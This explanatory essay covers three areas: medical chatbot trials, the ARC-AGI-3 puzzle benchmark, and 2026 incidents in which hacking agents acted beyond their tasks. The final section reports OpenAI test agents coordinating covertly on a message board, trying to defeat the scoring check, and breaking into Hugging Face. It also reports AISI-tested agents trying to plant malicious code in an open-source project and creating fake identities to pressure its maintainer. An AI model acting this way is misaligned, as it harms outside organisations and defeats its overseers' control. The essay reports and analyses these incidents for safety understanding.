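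Other doctors follow a model too readily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help, without being told beforehand that some of its answers and citations were wrong. The help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on the model when they should not have. Fortune describes another study, in which 67 per cent of doctors who had first advised against a treatment changed their minds after an AI recommended it. Whether those changes were good depends on whether the AI was right, which a patient would have to judge without medical training.

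### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean and colleagues tested what happens when patients talk to the model themselves. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, from hay fever and a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. The levels were self-care at home, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, going to hospital and calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Every scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

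The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, each received up to two scenarios and imagined being the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a level of care and named every condition they thought relevant. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

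They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and counted how often each model mentioned a relevant condition while talking with a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
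| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right care in 56.3 per cent. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2 per cent.

Chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing care. They did worse at naming relevant conditions, which the usual summary of "no better" understates. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users had named one, about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so.

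However, the fall from 94.9 to under 34.5 per cent may exaggerate how much was lost. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to match the doctors' answers. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because each side gave a single answer. The fall there was about 12 points, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people using it. Even when given all the facts, these models were wrong more than two times in five on this choice, which is the one that matters most to a patient.

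### Where the advice went missing

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations, about 26 points below what the models achieved when given the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did, so the larger drop came after the model had already mentioned a right answer.

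Participants had trouble recognising the correct condition when a model suggested it. The models typically suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants wrote down, 38.7 per cent were correct, so picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been almost as accurate.

To see what went wrong earlier, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which narrowed what the model would discuss.

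The models also made mistakes. One focused too much on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. Another gave somebody in Britain part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two conversations, the model started with a right answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. Some users caught errors, including one who steered Llama 3 back to the right condition after it had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone. Thirty conversations are enough to identify these kinds of failure but too few to estimate how common each one is.

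*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* attributes the problem to the difference between answering questions and asking them. A clinician has already chosen the facts that matter in an exam question, whereas a doctor in a consultation has to find them. According to the paper, the models had the knowledge to ask but not "the objective to ask". This explanation fits the incomplete messages well, but it can't explain why participants overlooked right answers already on the screen.

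### One headache and two answers

One scenario concerned a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Participants read that they were a 20-year-old student who had suddenly developed a severe headache at the cinema. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

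A Reuters report, carried in Newsmax's *Study* (2026), presents this as a matter of wording, since one user wrote of the "worst headache ever" and the other of a "terrible" one. But Bean and colleagues also note that only one user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, apparently the one who got the right advice. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, and a doctor would ask about it. The other user had read the word "suddenly" but probably didn't know it mattered.

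Even given the omission, the advice was unsafe, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list and is no safer to sleep off. GPT-4o could have asked how quickly the pain started. Anyone who followed its reply would have chosen to stay at home, the lowest of the five levels of care.

Neither user could have noticed the inconsistency, because each saw only one conversation. Resting in a dark room is ordinary advice for a migraine, so the wrong answer would have sounded sensible.

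### Tests that missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether developers could have predicted these results without recruiting people. They collected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions on which 60 per cent is roughly a pass. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right.

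The researchers also had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. The simulated results also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Adam Mahdi, one of the senior researchers, argues in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that AI systems need testing with diverse, real users, much as new medicines need clinical trials. The evidence supports him, at least for systems that patients will use without a doctor.

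### Replies to the trial and newer models

All three models date from 2024, and the participants used them between August and October of that year. In CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that current models answer health questions significantly better, citing internal company data. In the same article, Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that participants asked about invented illnesses and might behave differently with their own. They might describe pain more fully when they feel it themselves, or they might be too frightened to describe it well.

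In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who co-authored the trial answers the complaint about old models by saying that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. The available studies only partly support this, because most give written cases to a model without involving patients.

In the best known of these tests, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases in 16 variations each and found significant limitations in how it directed people with acute problems to the right level of care (summarised in AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that the design of such tests contributes to the failures they record. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*,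 which used Japanese cases, found that a general-purpose model repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action for urgent symptoms, and warned that anyone judging the answers by their fluency could easily miss this. In October 2026, Cai, Bi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, still using written cases (*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*).

Such tests can show whether a newer model gives better advice when it has the facts, but not whether patients now supply those facts or recognise the right suggestion. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them will do better.

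Systems that conduct the interview themselves might avoid part of the problem, since the patient no longer has to guess what is relevant. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes an early attempt at one hospital. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Even so, the true rate of such stops could be about 3 per cent. The study, which Google's parent company paid for, had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients did better than they would have otherwise. No randomised trial of the public using 2026 models for medical advice appears to have been published by early November 2026. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages.

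### Exam results as a reason to trust a chatbot

The claim that AI outperforms doctors is largely true of models that are given a professional's notes. A patient's own chatbot may be given only two sentences typed by somebody in pain. A patient who trusts the chatbot because of the exam results is assuming that those sentences contain the important symptom, that the model will ask if they don't, and that the patient will pick the right suggestion out of the reply. All three assumptions failed in some of the conversations Bean and colleagues read.

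Participants who had used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions, but after the trial they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, warns in the Oxford statement that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The headache case supports her warning. But the trial did not find that people chose worse care with chatbots than with their usual sources. Only about 43 per cent of choices were right overall, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were. A 2024 chatbot was probably about as safe as a search engine for deciding where to seek help. It was more dangerous for someone who trusted it because it had passed medical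 exams, and so stayed at home instead of calling a doctor.

When given the full scenario, the models in the trial could name a relevant condition almost every time, so the trial doesn't show that models know little medicine. AAFP suggests lower-stakes uses for that knowledge, such as explaining medical jargon or preparing questions for an appointment. With these uses, a doctor can still ask whether the headache came on suddenly.

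## Interactive puzzles that people solve and models long failed

Models scored higher than specialists on written tests in virology and medicine, but people at first did far better than models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking computer games. Members of the public typically spent about seven minutes on a game, and between them they solved every one. When the games came out in March 2026, every leading language model scored below 1 per cent, but six months later one model scored 99.9 per cent.

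### Playing without rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games, which the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built to measure how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes stand for or how to win. A model gets a few sentences of instructions and learns little more from them than that it is playing a game and should win.

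The player therefore has to work out the rules by trying things, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. One game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. Someone who has learned to move around it still has to discover which shapes are guards, how to deal with them and how the patrols move. Random moves sometimes solve the first level of each game, but later levels combine rules the player learned earlier.

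The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The foundation also kept 110 of the 135 games private to make it harder for developers to train models on them. It had learned to take such precautions from its earlier, static puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on those, the model used the correct number code for the colours, although the instructions did not mention the code. The model had probably been trained on many similar puzzles.

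### How efficiency becomes a score

Models earn points for solving levels in few actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model took, its score for that level is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. Only actions count, so a model can think for any length of time between them. Later levels carry more weight, with level 5 counting five times as much as level 1. An unfinished level scores zero, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished.

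A model can score low even if it solves every level, because the score also depends on how many actions it takes. In a hypothetical game with five levels, a model that finishes them all but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels but never solves the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67 per cent.

*momom2's shortform*, on a discussion forum, objects that squaring punishes below-human performance for no good reason and that the human baseline is noisy. Both complaints have some merit, but harsh scoring can't explain the first results. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so even the slowest finish scores (1/5)², or 4 per cent. The best model in March scored 0.50 per cent overall, so it must have left at least seven-eighths of the levels unfinished,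 counting later levels more heavily.

### What it means that people solved every game

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco. They earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each candidate game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The human result of 100 per cent therefore partly reflects how the foundation chose the games. It shows that ordinary people can solve each game without training, but not that any one person can solve them all.

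ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who played one game completed it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. These results don't support the blogger Alberto's claim, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that people reliably score above 90 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

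A model that scores 100 per cent has done much better than the average tester, because it has matched the median of those who finished, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. But even 48 per cent was far above any score a model had achieved by March.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 per cent

The best scores on the semi-private set, the 55 games that the foundation uses to test developers' models, rose quickly.

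| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure reflects a later change in the scoring. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was originally the second-best of ten players, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score under that rule, at 0.37 per cent.

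A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes each new picture to the model, carries out the model's moves and controls how much of the past the model can see. According to OpenAI, its models reason privately before they reply, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long.

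OpenAI turned on two settings already used in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that general settings available to every customer were fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not.

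ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and the Provider Adapter adds the developer's own ways of preserving reasoning and summarising. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tests Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent, 34 points more than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

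Weak elicitation had therefore hidden more than a third of the available score, even though the foundation had designed the standard test carefully and published its method. The standard harness is useful for comparing developers because every model plays under the same conditions. But the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions people played under, since they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. It is also closer to what customers get, so it better shows what someone could do with the model.

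Memory doesn't explain the whole improvement. On the standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September, and Sol with both settings on was still far from solving the easier public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. That comparison overstates the progress between models because the two scores come from different harnesses.

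With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. But people were still much cheaper. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### Whether the gap has really closed

Some harnesses supply a strategy as well as a memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happened in play and use it to plan. They reported a score of about 99 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing either model. Opus 4.8 had scored about 1.5 per cent on the official test. The two scores come from different sets of games, ARC Prize has not verified the higher one, and Zeng and colleagues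 reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result. Even so, the models could evidently do far more than they had in official testing.

Help of this kind doesn't always carry over to new games. A harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation concludes that scores achieved with such harnesses partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built them.

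The way the games present information may have accounted for some of the early failures. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of a grid. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 0.40 per cent on the official test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five text games without being told the rules. The text games are not exact equivalents, because some of the original puzzles depend on space and shape. The result still suggests that the model could work out hidden rules better than its official score indicated.

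Developers may also have trained their later models for this type of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

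People and models also seem to solve the games differently. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (October 2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues published recordings of 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games. Half of the successful human attempts involved qualitative descriptions of the game, compared with 14.3 per cent of the successful attempts by models. Astra's notes recorded coordinates, lengths and sequences of moves in a compact algebra of its own. Models may therefore still fail on puzzles that people find no harder than these, particularly where keeping exact records doesn't help. The new record shows that Astra can learn this family of games efficiently, but it doesn't establish a general ability to learn.

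### The wider case that models lack human abilities

ARC-AGI-3 fits a broader argument by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she writes that models can fail unexpectedly on problems very similar to ones they solve well. One of her examples is a word problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of which are a bit small. The answer is 190, and the size of the fruit doesn't affect it. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when a problem contained an irrelevant detail like this.

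Mitchell traces the unevenness to how models learn. People explore the world with their bodies, feel curious and care about what happens to them, while a language model learns mainly by predicting text. She quotes a stronger claim from a 2022 essay by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence."

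Astra's results are a problem for part of this argument. ARC-AGI-3 requires players to seek information by acting, which Mitchell lists among the things that distinguish people from models, and Astra did this with fewer actions than the human baseline. LeCun and Browning could reply that Astra did not learn from language alone, since developers now also train models by rewarding them for solving problems. But then no one could use their claim to predict what current models will be unable to do.

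Having a body may also matter less than Mitchell expects. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, controls robots much better than the company's earlier models, even on tasks it was never trained to do. In a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most purpose-built systems. These are Anthropic's own claims, and a simulation is much simpler than a real kitchen or building site.

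Mitchell's main observation is harder to dismiss because it is about consistency, not the highest score a model can reach. A model can excel at one version of a problem and fail at the next, as Opus 5 did on Witness. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi reports that the researcher Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", so even admirers of the newest models remark on their unevenness.

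The foundation's paper argues more specifically that current models do well wherever they have enough knowledge of a field and developers can check answers automatically, as with much computer code. If so, the unevenness reflects where developers have collected data and built ways to check results. It is therefore partly predictable, and developers can remove a particular weakness if they are willing to pay for it.

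### How experts come to underrate models

People who know models well can misjudge them because they see so many mistakes. As a model improves, its users expect more of it and give it harder work, and the remaining errors become more irritating. An engineer who spends all day correcting a model may have a long list of its faults and hardly notice how much of the work it now does unaided. She may then underrate what the model can do elsewhere and how much better the next one will be.

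This account of human psychology is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. Someone who spends all day correcting a model may also know about real limits that others overlook. Still, experts do sometimes underestimate progress, as they did with ARC-AGI-3. Before its launch, the foundation expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than AI, even if models learned to complete the games. It has since reported that this was wrong, and that models that work out a game's rules usually play about as efficiently as people. Others did better by looking at the trend. In July, when the record was 7.8 per cent, Alberto observed that extending the trend would put models near the top of the scale by the end of the year.

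### From visible mistakes to harmlessness

Anyone can play the public games and watch recordings of models playing them, so this capability gap was unusually easy to see. In July, the recordings showed GPT-5.6 Sol getting stuck on puzzles that many untrained people could solve. A viewer might naturally have concluded that such a model couldn't do anything very dangerous.

That conclusion fails if the dangerous task doesn't depend on the ability the model lacks. OpenAI says that Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, so its results on the games were a very poor guide to its mathematical ability. They would have been an equally poor guide to its ability to persuade, since an AI can change people's minds about an issue such as the pension age without being good at mazes.

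A model's mistake also offers little reassurance if it is about to disappear. Plans for the next year based on the March scores would have rested on a false premise by September. Nobody can know in advance how long a particular failure will last, but it is less likely to last if scores are already rising, if a different harness removes much of it, or if developers can automatically check whether the model succeeded. All three were true of ARC-AGI-3 by the end of July. Mistakes in open-ended work, where it is hard to say what a right answer looks like, may last much longer.

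The inference is stronger when a model lacks an ability the harm would require. An agent working alone in an unfamiliar computer system also has to explore, infer how things work and remember what it learned over a long series of actions. A model that couldn't do this in a simple game, even with good elicitation, would probably struggle in a real network. The March scores therefore provided some reassurance about agents acting on their own. Sol's low score in July provided less, because the official harness discarded reasoning that ChatGPT and Codex would have kept.

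Reliability over long work is probably the most important ability of this kind. If an agent must complete ten stages in a row and succeeds at each one 90 per cent of the time, it will finish the job in only about 35 per cent of attempts (0.9¹⁰), which would make it a poor employee. But if it can start again after each failure, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 88 per cent chance of finishing at least once in five attempts. A human partner who corrects its errors could raise the odds further. Unreliability offers the most protection when the agent works alone and one mistake would expose the attempt or prevent another.

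## Cyber agents: polite assistants that broke into real systems in 2026

Breaking into a computer network takes many steps, each depending on the ones before it, so it is a good test of how well an agent's unreliability protects against harm. By mid-2026 that protection was weakening. Models could complete simulated attacks that would take a skilled person days, and in July agents from two developers attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also available to the public at the time as a courteous assistant.

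### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

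Those challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to link many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and finally copy sensitive data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours.

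In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version was better on this range, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the two were equally capable. A second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The April version never finished it, and the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

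The human data in this comparison are weak. The 20 hours are an estimate, and AISI gives no success rate for specialists, so the results show an ability but don't measure a capability gap. Even among its shorter, self-contained tasks, AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third, and it had few timings for the six longest tasks.

The range is also easier than a real network. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In July 2026 AISI said its ranges still lacked such defenders and penalties. In a company with an alert security team, one clumsy step could end the attack. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. But Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit on how much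 text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

AISI also uses its shorter tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that leading models complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling every 8 months, or just under threefold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer be used to measure the limit of its ability.

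Later tests have used real products. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes giving models ordinary commercial software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. OpenAI's Astra did much better than an earlier model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI's own test used 20 serious software flaws made public so recently that they were unlikely to be in Astra's training data. Astra exploited far more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

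### What OpenAI had asked its agents to do

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real company with a working security team. OpenAI had not planned the attack and was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a specified weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. It intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another.

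METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes the internal model as similar in scale to Sol and trained for abilities including persistence and working with other agents.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no route to the flag. ExploitGym's designers had not intended this, and they estimate that it affects 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

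### From a note asking for help to an attack by 700 agents

The behavior behind the attack began in training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in a shared service that OpenAI ran and its agents used to install software. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By late May agents had also used the service to reach the internet, and one OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff decided not to stop the run. The agents' heavy traffic crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

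A day later, agents stuck on their tasks found another way to leave messages. One asked for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 were posting. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the new board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and a few agents assigned jobs to hundreds of others.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so they could have submitted the flag and received full marks.

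On 10 July an agent found login credentials on the public internet for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next day agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into the company's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Most of the agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

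OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week later. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July a security alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity inside its own network, where agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that day. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and on 20 July the two companies compared their evidence and found that it matched. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

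Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed signals in May and June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some of them should have prompted an earlier response. It adds that the company's automated monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests.

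### Why the agents attacked

In July, Fortune reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as trying to find solutions online. METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. METR's account fits the evidence better. The agents could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have helped them little. According to OpenAI's own summary, many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. Hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to find out how its work is scored.

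Neither report describes a wish to harm Hugging Face, but many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and noted that the goal was still a solution. METR found that agents joined because they expected the shared research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". It is therefore not very reassuring that the agents lacked malice, since agents that meant no harm broke into a company while describing the act as outside their task.

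METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the dates they could examine, a restriction Fortune also points out. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the removals did not affect its main conclusions. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They did not catch it lying, but it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so it may have made those agents look better intentioned or more skilful than they were.

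### 122 runs on the live internet

Later the same month, on 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its own systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. It had been running agents on two hacking challenges, and when it checked all 122 runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Judging which model is more prone to such conduct also requires considering how many runs each had.

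The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. With a sample of that size, the underlying rate under these conditions could plausibly be from 4 to 14 per cent. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in the most serious case, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer into accepting the code. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not anticipated conduct this severe.

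AISI had chosen some of the conditions that made this possible. Its *Incident Report* says it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out whether criminals could misuse them. OpenAI's account says the instructions named the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. But according to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

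Out-Law also reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were publicity stunts to advertise powerful products. The suspicion is reasonable, since developers benefit when people think their models are formidable, but it is hard to reconcile with the evidence. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, METR read the agents' messages itself, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

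Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and the company's next model, Astra, 0 per cent. AISI tested Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. These tests ran entirely in simulation, and their results were less favourable. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra still took actions of this kind in a minority of cases, even when the task made its limits explicit. According to Socket, OpenAI also reported independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source projects and created fake identities.

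OpenAI's finding and AISI's can both be right, because a model can stay within its limits on some tasks and exceed them on others. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that applies to the 0 per cent result: an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### What a chat user could have known

Someone who used GPT-5.6 Sol in July to plan a holiday would have found it helpful and polite, and would have seen no sign in the conversation of what other copies of the model were doing. If they had asked it to break into a company's servers, OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked the request before the model could attempt it, so they couldn't have learned whether it was able to. A research model drove most of the attack, and nobody outside OpenAI could chat with it.

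AISI had published Mythos Preview's results in April, so anyone who read them knew that a model could complete a long simulated attack. But even those readers could easily have misjudged what an ordinary user can do with such a model. AISI stresses that its tests do not necessarily reflect what the public can access, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

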